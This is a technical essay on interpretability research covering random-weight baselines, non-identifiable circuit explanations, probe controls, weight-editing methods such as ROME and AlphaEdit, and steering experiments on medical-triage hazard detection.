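A positive result on a random network does not necessarily refute a method. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z contains their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same strengths along new directions. An autoencoder that recovers those directions describes the activations correctly, even though training did not create that structure. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random layers can make data look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect explains their results.

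Autoencoders do sometimes extract far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones, as in work on chess games that Heap and colleagues cite. They suggest that language is different because its concepts are already sparse in the input: most words occur rarely, whereas a useful chess concept may be common.

Méloux and colleagues also concede that the layers that failed their test contain information about parts of speech, but the model didn't have to compute it. They want researchers to report how far the trained model's result exceeds the random model's.

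How much this matters depends on the goal. If the airline's engineers only want to detect invented refund rules, they don't need proof that the model computed anything. But if the signal is already in the words, an ordinary text classifier can find it without the model's activations. If the engineers want to explain why the model invented a rule, they need the comparison with an untrained network, because their claim is about what the model learned.

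### Several explanations for the same behaviour

A circuit is a set of components that still reproduces a behaviour after researchers ablate everything else. Circuits can be spurious explanations even though ablation tests causes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Many remained when they kept only the smallest circuits that reproduced the behaviour.

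Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when several answers fit the observations equally well, so collecting more observations of the same kind won't show which is correct. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a two-component network, and their example adapts easily to the airline. Suppose components A and B each switch on when a message mentions refunds, and the assistant quotes the invented rule if at least one of them is on. One engineer ablates B, sees that the rule still appears, and concludes that A is the circuit, while another ablates A and concludes that it is B. Both accounts reproduce the assistant's behaviour on every message, as does the correct account, which includes both components. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the correct account and leaves a tie between A and B.

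The engineers can settle the question by instead forcing on one component at a time for a message about baggage. The invented rule appears whether they force on A or B, and only the explanation that includes both components predicts both results. An engineer who thought A alone caused the fault would remove it and find the fault unchanged. In a real network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

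Activation patching has the same limit. In a given experiment, the effect of swapping an activation has one correct value. But that value doesn't establish that the mechanism is in that component, because the network may have a redundant pathway.

Probes are non-identifiable for the simpler reason that many boundaries can separate the same labelled examples. If every invented answer in the airline's data mentions a number of days and no genuine answer does, a probe that detects numbers will score as well as one that detects invented answers.

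### Controls for a claimed explanation

Most of these problems have inexpensive checks. For a probe that is supposed to detect invented policies, the engineers could run the following.

| Control | What the engineers do | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Train the same probe on randomised copies of the model | The signal doesn't depend on what the model learned |
| Shuffled labels | Assign the labels at random and train again | The probe is memorising, or test examples have leaked into training |
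| Bag of words | Train a classifier that sees only how often each word occurs | The team doesn't need activations |
| Held-out data | Test on topics and phrasings absent from training | The probe relies on a quirk of the training set |
| Stated uncertainty | Repeat with other samples and random seeds, and report the range | The result may be luck |

A probe for emergencies in medical triage needs the same controls.

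To turn the random-weight comparison into a significance test, Méloux and colleagues count how many of B random copies score at least as well as the real model. If k of them do, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Suppose the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on the real model, and two of twenty random copies score at least as high. Then p = 3/21, or 0.14, and the engineers can't rule out that random weights would do as well. If no copy reaches 0.85, p = 1/21, or 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. Twenty copies are enough for a basic test, which doesn't require retraining the language model.

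Randomising all the weights tests whether a result depends on training at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the trained layers add anything to them. Méloux and colleagues also suggest rotating the activations at random, which takes even less compute. This is a good check on claims about single neurons, but it is useless for a linear probe, because the probe's direction can rotate with the data and give the same score.

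An explanation can pass these tests and still be wrong. An account of the refund rule that names only component A, for example, could beat every random network. Some engineers would rather skip the statistics and judge an explanation by whether it helps with a concrete task. Méloux and colleagues sympathise, but point out that a measure of usefulness can also produce false positives like the dead salmon result if it has no random baseline or estimate of uncertainty. They don't ask for these controls in exploratory work, where the aim is to generate hypotheses. An engineer can therefore browse latents for ideas about the refund rule without the controls, as long as she applies them before changing the assistant.

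## Editing a single fact in a model's weights

Model editing changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer about one fact, without general retraining. If it worked reliably, engineers could correct a wrong refund deadline almost as easily as a programmer changes 90 to 30 in source code. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They searched for where a model recalls a fact, then changed one matrix there.

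### Tracing a fact through the model

The largest GPT-2 model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, their form of activation patching, to find the activations behind this answer.

They first save the activations from a clean run on the normal prompt. Then comes a corrupted run. Before the first layer, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model can hardly tell which building the prompt is about and "Seattle" becomes unlikely. Finally, they repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, but overwrite one activation, at one token and one layer, with its saved value from the clean run. The effect of that activation is

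effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Repeating the last run for every token and layer maps which activations can restore the answer. In a trace of a similar prompt from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.46, that activation would recover about half of the lost probability.

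Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single activation recovered up to 8.7 points. As expected, activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt mattered, because the model is about to answer there. Surprisingly, activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also mattered, long before the model has to name a city. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward networks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention.

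In a further test, Meng and colleagues held the feed-forward networks at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so its effect must depend partly on the feed-forward networks above it. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

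### Rewriting one matrix

A feed-forward network consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a key-value store. The key is its input k, a vector that identifies the subject. The value is its output Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. An edit that changes the Space Needle's stored location to Paris must make the same key retrieve a different value.

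To get the key, the researchers run the model on about fifty short random texts followed by "Space Needle" and average the vectors that reach W at the last token. They find the new value v by optimisation, adjusting a vector until the model answers "Paris" when that vector replaces the layer's output. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the Space Needle remains a tower. The edited matrix is

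W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here v − Wk is the difference between the value the researchers want and the one the matrix currently returns. The matrix C records which directions keys usually point in, estimated from Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ steers the change away from the directions that other keys use most. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For the key q of any other subject, the output changes by

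(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. If it is 0.1 for some other building, that building's value shifts by a tenth of the correction. The formula keeps these shifts as small as possible on average. "Rank-one" means that every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector. This makes the edit simple to describe, but it still changes nearly every weight in W.

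To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. An edit counts as successful if the model then gives the new, false answer a higher probability than the old one. They also tested paraphrases, and neighbouring subjects that should not change, such as other buildings in Seattle. For GPT-2 XL, the percentages were:

| Method | New answer preferred | Also on paraphrases | Neighbouring facts intact |
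|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed too much and restricted fine-tuning generalised poorly, whereas ROME generalised well without changing too much. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from edited models. They were 1.8 times more likely to choose ROME's text than restricted fine-tuning's as more consistent with the new fact, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

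Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to state that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The model then wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit clearly affected more than the sentence used to insert the new claim, but the model invented details to go with it. If an airline's assistant did this, it would repeat the original fault. Meng and colleagues warn about such guesses, and present ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to maintain models.

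### Why the trace does not choose the layer

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts. Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact. If tracing identifies where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work better at layers where its tracing effect is large.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they edited nine of the model's 28 layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. They compared this score with the tracing effect at the same layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts for which tracing found more information there. At most layers the correlation was close to zero.

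In a regression, the edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found nearly the same with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, a task almost identical to the tracing experiment.

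A trace shows which activations carry the information during a run, but an editor needs to know where changing the weights would alter the answer with the least damage. Even a correct trace may not show this. In an ordinary program, one function may calculate a refund and another may print it. A debugger may correctly locate the amount in the first function, but a programmer could also change the result by overwriting it in the second. Transformers may allow something similar because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute, although they don't test this hypothesis.

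Tracing is still useful for finding general patterns, despite their result. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works best on average. Meng and colleagues also found that edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best in the middle layers, in line with their average traces. But tracing doesn't show which layer is best for editing a particular fact, so an engineer can skip the trace and use the layer that works best on average. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact at that layer, since edits at many other layers would have succeeded too.

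### Related facts that stay the same

Suppose an engineer edits a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model should then also place the tower in Italy and list it among Rome's landmarks, but still give the same height. Cohen and colleagues call these further changes ripple effects. They built a benchmark to test for them and found that prominent editing methods often failed to update the related facts (*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, 2023).

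Some failures follow from how ROME works. It attaches a new value to the key for one subject, so a question about the city of Rome uses a different key and may not retrieve the new value. Meng and colleagues note that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

Edited models also struggle with questions that need several steps. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) found that models did worst on the two-step questions in Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, and other work found that accuracy falls further with each additional step. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead calls logical generalisation the hardest category, since the model has to combine the new fact with rules it already knows. Either weakness would be serious in a support assistant. Customers are more likely to ask whether they can still claim for a flight three weeks ago than to ask what the refund deadline is, so the model has to apply the deadline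 to their case.

Edits can also change facts they should leave alone. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations in the model's latent space. That would fit the formula above, in which an edit affects other subjects in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the edited subject's key, whether or not the facts are logically related.

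### When the edited model has to write the answer

Editing research usually tests models under teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it. Suppose the question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is "Horacio Coppola". Even if the edited model would start with a different first name, the test software supplies "Horacio" and gives the model credit for predicting "Coppola". In actual use, the model continues from its own output, so a wrong first token can make the rest of the answer wrong.

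Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods on questions the models had originally answered wrongly. Each edited model generated its own answer, including where it ended, and another language model judged whether the answer was correct. Average success was 38.5% for Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. GRACE and WISE, two methods that store corrections outside the original weights, lowered this average, and the other four methods averaged 52%.

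Experiments with ROME on Llama-3-8b show where the losses come from. ROME scored 98.5% under teacher forcing with only the question as input. Adding a task instruction to the prompt lowered the score to 93.0%, and having the model continue from its own tokens instead of the correct ones lowered it to 85.1%. Replacing token-by-token matching with a judge brought it to 78.3%. All of these tests cut off the answer at the length of the correct one. When the model had to stop by itself, the score fell to 55.6%.

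So teacher forcing accounts for only part of the fall, and for most methods the stopping rule accounts for more of it. Edited models often wrote the right words and then kept generating text. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Another, asked about April Fools' Day, correctly answered "April 1st" but added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". A strict judge may be harsh on mere repetition, but false additions can mislead readers, as when a customer reads a correct refund deadline followed by a false exception.

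The same comparison for several methods on Llama-3-8b, in percent, shows that a single edit is the easy case:

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, free answer | 1,000 edits, free answer | Unrelated questions intact after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0 | 56.0 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| ROME (refined version) | 98.7 | 69.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
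| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 100.0 |

GRACE leaves unrelated answers unchanged because it stores its corrections in a separate memory, but those corrections rarely appear in free-form answers. The methods that change weights one fact at a time make the model almost unusable after 1,000 edits, and the damage starts much earlier. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of twenty, later batches quickly erased the first, and each new batch was harder to insert. A newer method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) was better than its competitors at preserving Llama-3.1-8B's ability to follow instructions about edited facts, but its overall score still fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

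### Keeping a model intact over thousands of edits

Each ROME edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already changed, and nothing in the formula protects those earlier edits. MEMIT, a successor to ROME by some of the same researchers, spreads changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts together. For each layer it looks for a change Δ that minimises

λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

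The columns of K₁ and V₁ are the keys and new values of all the facts to be changed. K₀ and V₀ are keys and values that should stay the same, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between making the changes and preserving the rest. The method works much better in one large batch than one fact at a time, but a team that discovers errors week by week can't wait for the full list.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) puts a stricter limit on the change. It multiplies Δ by a projection matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0. The edited layer then gives

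(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and its output for every key in K₀ is unchanged, however large the edit is. A further term protects facts from earlier edits. The guarantee covers only the keys in the sample K₀, and the method needs directions that those keys leave practically unused.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the method's main results. After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, Llama3-8B preferred the new answer in 99% of cases and on 93% of paraphrases. But the score for neighbouring facts dropped from 89% to 69%, possibly because those facts' keys were not in the protected sample. The method also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with little loss on neighbouring facts, but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose layers have a somewhat different structure.

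Suresh and Hariharan found that after 5,000 edits, success fell to about 49% in all four models they tested. The test only measures which of two answers the model assigns a higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50%. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered to 98% and Llama3-8B to 69%, while the other two stayed near 48%. The researchers can't say whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had meanwhile fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1. They also found incoherent text after editing, even where the probability scores matched those in the original paper, and could not establish whether the editing or the published code was responsible.

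Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, attribute the collapse to the growth of the weights. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the upper bound on the size of the edited matrix grows in proportion to the number of edits. Methods that account for earlier edits, such as AlphaEdit, reduce this to logarithmic growth. Liu and colleagues derive an update that, for a single layer, produces the same weights after each edit as computing all the edits so far jointly from the original model. The bound then stays constant.

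With this update they made 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, one at a time. The model still gave the target answer the highest probability for 91.3% of the edited CounterFact prompts, and its MMLU accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. On zsRE, a question-answering benchmark, success was 90.9% on the original questions and 84.5% on rephrased ones. This is a large improvement on the collapse that Yang and colleagues observed, and it undermines any claim that sequential editing must destroy a model. But edit success was again measured from the model's probabilities, without having it write an answer and stop.

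The CounterFact results are weaker on other measures. Only 49.0% of paraphrases produced the target answer, and the score for leaving other facts unchanged was 8.8%, down from 11.3% after 1,000 edits. The 8.8% is less alarming if an unedited model would also score poorly. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), an unedited Llama-3 model scored only 35.7% on one such measure for about half of the prompts, and zero for the rest. Without the unedited model's score on the same test, we can't tell how much of the shortfall the edits caused.

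Other recent editors, including UltraEdit and RLEdit, reach 20,000 edits by a different method. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the stability of these two to a simple step. Before computing a change, both editors rescale the vectors they work with by a running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed this step. With it, edits in the second half of a sequence worked better if the editor had already processed the first half, apparently because the earlier edits had improved its estimates of the mean and standard deviation.

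### Correcting the refund rule by other means

Fine-tuning is the closest alternative to ROME because it also changes the weights. ROME didn't consistently outperform it in Yang and colleagues' tests. For a single correction on Llama-2-7b-chat, fine-tuning succeeded on 61.1% of questions and 56.0% of paraphrases, compared with 58.5% and 41.1% for ROME. ROME did better on Llama-3-8b. After 1,000 edits, fine-tuning retained far more corrections than ROME but preserved almost none of the model's unrelated answers. However, that test trained the model on one fact after another. A team would normally train on its corrections together, mixed with ordinary examples to protect everything else, so the result is weak evidence about careful fine-tuning.

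Putting the new fact in the prompt is simpler still. This did best on Cohen and colleagues' ripple benchmark, ahead of the methods that changed weights, probably because the model can combine the fact with the rest of the question as it answers. Yang and colleagues left prompt-based methods out of their comparison, but concede that these may do better at answering questions.

A prompt can't hold thousands of corrections, so a retrieval system searches a collection of documents and adds only the relevant ones. The model may still give the answer it learned in training. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) therefore presents LightEdit, a method that also lowers the probability of the original answer while the model writes. Its developers report that LightEdit outperformed existing lifelong editing methods on three benchmarks,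 but they made the comparison themselves, so it needs independent confirmation.

For the airline, putting the policy page in the prompt is a better choice than editing the weights. The page contains the exceptions as well as the deadline, staff can replace it when the policy changes, and removing it restores the old behaviour. A ROME edit needs a fact with a subject and a single answer, and an invented refund rule may not exist in the model in that form. Even after a perfect edit for "the refund deadline is", the assistant could still invent a rule about vouchers. Steering would also leave the weights unchanged, but it needs access to the model's activations on every run. Editing makes more sense for someone who distributes a model's weights and can't control the prompts or documents others use with it. They would have to test the edited model's free-form answers, including answers to questions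 that depend on the new fact.

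## Correcting missed emergencies in medical triage

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so engineers can remove a bad correction without lasting damage. It looks most promising where the activations already contain the right answer but the model's text does not. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in medical triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent care. A linear probe on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, a chat model from Alibaba, separated hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's answers identified only 65 of the 144 hazards. Basu and colleagues tried four interpretability methods to correct the 79 misses, and the best one corrected 19.

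### The cases and the scoring

The test set has 400 patient messages. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of these describe a hazard, such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. The other 200 are real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 of them contain a hazard. Three physicians assigned the labels. Not every hazard is an emergency. The 132 physician-written ones include 21 privacy problems and 16 cases of patients not taking their medicine as prescribed.

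The model was prompted to act as a triage assistant, assess whether the message contained a clinical hazard, and recommend an action. It answered in free text, and a program counted the hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

This keyword search overlooked many good answers. In the prompt, a care coordinator passes on the patient's message, so the model often advised the coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider, which the search did not recognise. With a refined search, Qwen's measured sensitivity (the share of hazards it catches) rises from 0.451 to 0.729, or from 65 hazards to 105. So Qwen had apparently caught about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed. Basu and colleagues disclose this, but their headline figures and all their steering results use the original search.

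### What the probe's score means

Basu and colleagues report a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, which they calculate by subtracting the sensitivity of 45% from the AUROC of 98%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because sensitivity depends on the threshold and AUROC doesn't. A program that flags every message, for example, has a sensitivity of 100%. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly, and Qwen's answers were right in 70% when scored with the original program.

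The composition of the test set also helps the probe. Hazards make up 66% of the physician-written messages but only 6% of the real ones. Suppose a classifier can only tell which set a message comes from, and gives physician-written messages a score of 1 and real ones a score of 0. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 ways to pair a hazard with a benign case. The classifier ranks a pair correctly if the hazard is physician-written and the benign case is real. If both come from the same set, they tie, which counts as half:

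AUROC = (132 × 188 + ½ × (132 × 68 + 12 × 188)) / 36,864 = 0.83

Invented and real messages probably differ in style, so a probe could easily learn to tell them apart. A probe that relied on this difference would be 80% accurate, ten points above Qwen, without any medical knowledge.

The probe must have learned more than this, though. An AUROC of 0.982 means it ranks only about 680 pairs in the wrong order. Even if both messages in all of these pairs were physician-written, the AUROC on the physician-written set would still be about 0.92. If both were real messages in every case, the AUROC on the real set would be only about 0.70. Basu and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two sets, so we don't know how well the probe works on the real messages, which most resemble actual use.

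Much of the signal seems to be in the words themselves. Basu and colleagues trained the probe on activations averaged over all input tokens, and at layer 0 this average is close to a word count. The probe scored 0.964 there and 0.954 at layer 3, and later layers added less than 0.03. A bag-of-words classifier, a standard control for probes, might do almost as well, but Basu and colleagues don't report one.

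The paper's result supports the claim that a classifier trained on physicians' labels can detect hazards from Qwen's activations. This is weaker than the paper's claim that the model "knows that it knows", because the labels supply the medical judgement and Qwen may never have made it itself.

Researchers can test for hidden knowledge more fairly by applying the same measure to the probe and to the model's output. *Inside-Out* (2025) did this for factual questions by measuring how often each scored a correct answer above a wrong one. The probe did better than the output in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact, by an average of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small mainly because asking the model whether a given answer was true worked much better than the other ways of using its output. The gap between probe and output is therefore real, but its size depends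 on the model and on how people question it.

### Concept-bottleneck models

The first of the four methods needs a special kind of model. A concept-bottleneck model reaches its answer in two steps:

input x → concepts c → answer y

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes the original design. In a triage version, the first step might score a message for "pregnant", "takes ibuprofen" and "has a headache", and the second step would compute urgency from those three scores alone. A nurse who notices that the score for "pregnant" is wrongly 0 can set it to 1, and the model recomputes the urgency. This is similar to changing a variable in a debugger. But even in the original experiments, such corrections helped some models more than others with similar accuracy.

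A concept bottleneck is harder to impose on a language model, because no list of concepts covers everything the model needs to write a sentence. If the model has a route around the concepts, it may learn to use that instead. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether raising one concept, such as "sport", made the model write about it. This worked hardly better than chance without an extra training step designed to keep the concepts' information out of the other route.

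Basu and colleagues used Steerling-8B, a model with 8.4 billion parameters and 33,732 labelled concepts. For an activation h, it computes the strength of concept i as

sᵢ = σ(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It then passes on the sum s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + …, where eᵢ is the vector for concept i. To steer the model, the researchers overwrite some of the strengths. The company that built it claims in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) that users can suppress or amplify concepts this way without retraining. The software page from Guide Labs also mentions a small correction term beside the concepts, so the concepts may not carry everything.

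The same page describes Steerling-8B as a base model, meaning it wasn't further trained to follow instructions. This makes it a poor choice for a test that starts with an instruction. Before steering, it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the benign messages, so it hardly distinguished between them.

### Errors corrected and correct answers broken

For each method, Basu and colleagues counted how many missed emergencies it corrected and how many detected emergencies it caused the model to miss. The concept results cover only the physician-written messages.

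| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: 20 hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 hazard latents of a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: random latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
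| Qwen: truthfulness vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: truthfulness vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Concept steering did no better than changing concepts at random. Among the fixed levels from 0 to 1, switching the hazard concepts off worked best, though it should have worked worst if those concepts make the model notice hazards. The results look much like those of asking the model again. After the researchers set random concepts to zero, Steerling-8B flagged 31% of the hazards it had missed before and 38% of those it had caught. Its first answer was therefore a poor predictor of its second, which means the misses were not stable errors that steering could correct.

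Basu and colleagues picked 20 sparse autoencoder latents that were more active on hazards than on benign messages. They set each latent to its average strength in the cases Qwen had detected and rebuilt the activation at layer 14 from the result, but none of Qwen's answers changed.

The other two methods are almost identical. Both use the usual difference between two averages, here for the 65 detected and the 79 missed hazards, scaled to length one:

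v = (h̄ detected − h̄ missed) / ‖h̄ detected − h̄ missed‖

Both then add a multiple of v to the activation at the last token, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. The method that Basu and colleagues call activation patching is a form of steering, because it adds a vector instead of copying an activation from another run. They call the layer-23 version a "truthfulness separator vector", a term from *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025), where it refers to a vector trained to make hallucinations easier to detect. The triage result doesn't test the method in that paper.

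### Why the researchers think steering failed

Concept steering in Steerling-8B may have failed because the steered concepts had nearly the same average strength in detected and missed cases, 0.053 and 0.051. Raising the missed cases to the level of the detected ones therefore changes very little. Basu and colleagues instead attribute the failure to sparsity. They found that 99.92% of the concept strengths were below 0.01 and infer that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the output. But a short message should leave most of the 33,732 concepts off, and the remaining 0.08% still amounts to about 27 concepts per message.

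They suggest that steering with the sparse autoencoder had no effect because later layers compensated for the change at layer 14. This is plausible, but the lack of an effect is their only evidence for it. They could have tested it by checking whether the difference between steered and unsteered activations shrinks from layer to layer.

Their third explanation is that Qwen encodes danger across many directions. They used the logit lens to track six words, including "911", "emergency" and "ambulance". These words ranked about 13,000th on average out of 152,064 tokens, even in the last layer and for hazards that Qwen detected. But at the end of the prompt, the logit lens ranks candidates for the first word of the answer. An answer that recommends an ambulance rarely starts with "ambulance", so these low ranks are unsurprising however the model encodes danger. The modest effect of the truthfulness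 vector fits the explanation better, since a single direction may capture only part of what separates detected from missed cases.

### How far to trust the steering results

The sparse autoencoder was too weak for a fair test. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 latents. Each token activated an average of 1,455 latents, compared with fewer than 300 in the much larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Nearly a quarter of the latents were significantly associated with hazards, so the dictionary hardly isolated the concept. They trained their own autoencoder because they believed no ready-made one existed for this model, but Neuronpedia's *Qwen2.5-7B-IT* page lists a release from September 2025 with about 131,000 latents.

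It's also suspicious that nothing changed in any condition. Doubling the strength of the hazard latents had no effect, and neither did changing random latents. Later layers may have compensated for every change, but a software fault that kept the changes from reaching the model would give the same result. Basu and colleagues report no positive control for this method, such as steering the model towards refusal, to distinguish these possibilities.

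The truthfulness vector did change answers, but the researchers seem to have tested it on the same cases they used to build it. Their appendix explains how they left each case out when choosing concepts for it. It describes no such precaution for the vector. This matters because even a random split of the 144 cases would produce two slightly different averages, and a vector between them would separate those same cases to some degree. The expected separation, in standard deviations, is roughly

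√(k × (1/65 + 1/79))

where k is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. Basu and colleagues report a separation of 0.97, which a random split would match if k were about 34. Nobody has reported k for these messages, but the activations have 3,584 dimensions.

The keyword problem also affects the vector. If Qwen answered half of the "missed" cases acceptably but in other words, the vector partly represents a difference in phrasing. In some of the 19 corrections, Qwen may only have switched to a phrase the program recognised. Basu and colleagues argue that the program doesn't bias the comparison, because they applied it to both steered and unsteered answers, but it would still count a change of wording as a correction.

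Chance may explain some of the changes too. The baseline answers were sampled randomly, while the steered ones used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Qwen might have missed a hazard in one sampled answer and caught it in the next. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) handles this better in its study of factual questions. It collects one greedy and five sampled answers to each question, then separates errors where at least one of the six answers is correct from errors where none is. It also cautions that these groups show only whether a correct answer is reachable, not whether the model knows it.

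The most important missing figure is the number of false alarms under steering. A vector that makes Qwen recommend a doctor more often will catch more hazards even if Qwen gets no better at recognising them. At strength 10, the vector raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80. If it also changed Qwen's answer on 24% of the benign messages that Qwen had correctly left alone, the same rate as for missed hazards, it would add about 52 false alarms to the existing 40.

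The vector probably has some specific effect. At strength 5 it corrected ten more answers than it broke, while a random direction broke six more than it corrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10. They tried a more safety-focused prompt on Steerling-8B but not on Qwen, so the best steering result has no prompting baseline.

### Steering for accuracy elsewhere

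Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, ran a more carefully controlled test on 1,273 multiple-choice medical questions, which avoid most of the trouble with scoring free text. Liu targeted questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, only about five points better than always guessing the more common kind.

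Liu tried 29 settings of fixed steering vectors, and none reliably improved accuracy. A refusal vector had the expected effect, so the steering code worked. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, but the changes didn't favour the correct ones. Completely removing the direction that reveals the error lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. One possible reason is superposition, meaning that this direction may overlap with others the model needs to answer correctly. Liu notes that the direction might also itself be necessary for correct reasoning, and that the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

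A small trained network that could adjust each activation differently did better, raising accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. This method needs no access to activations but uses ten times the compute.

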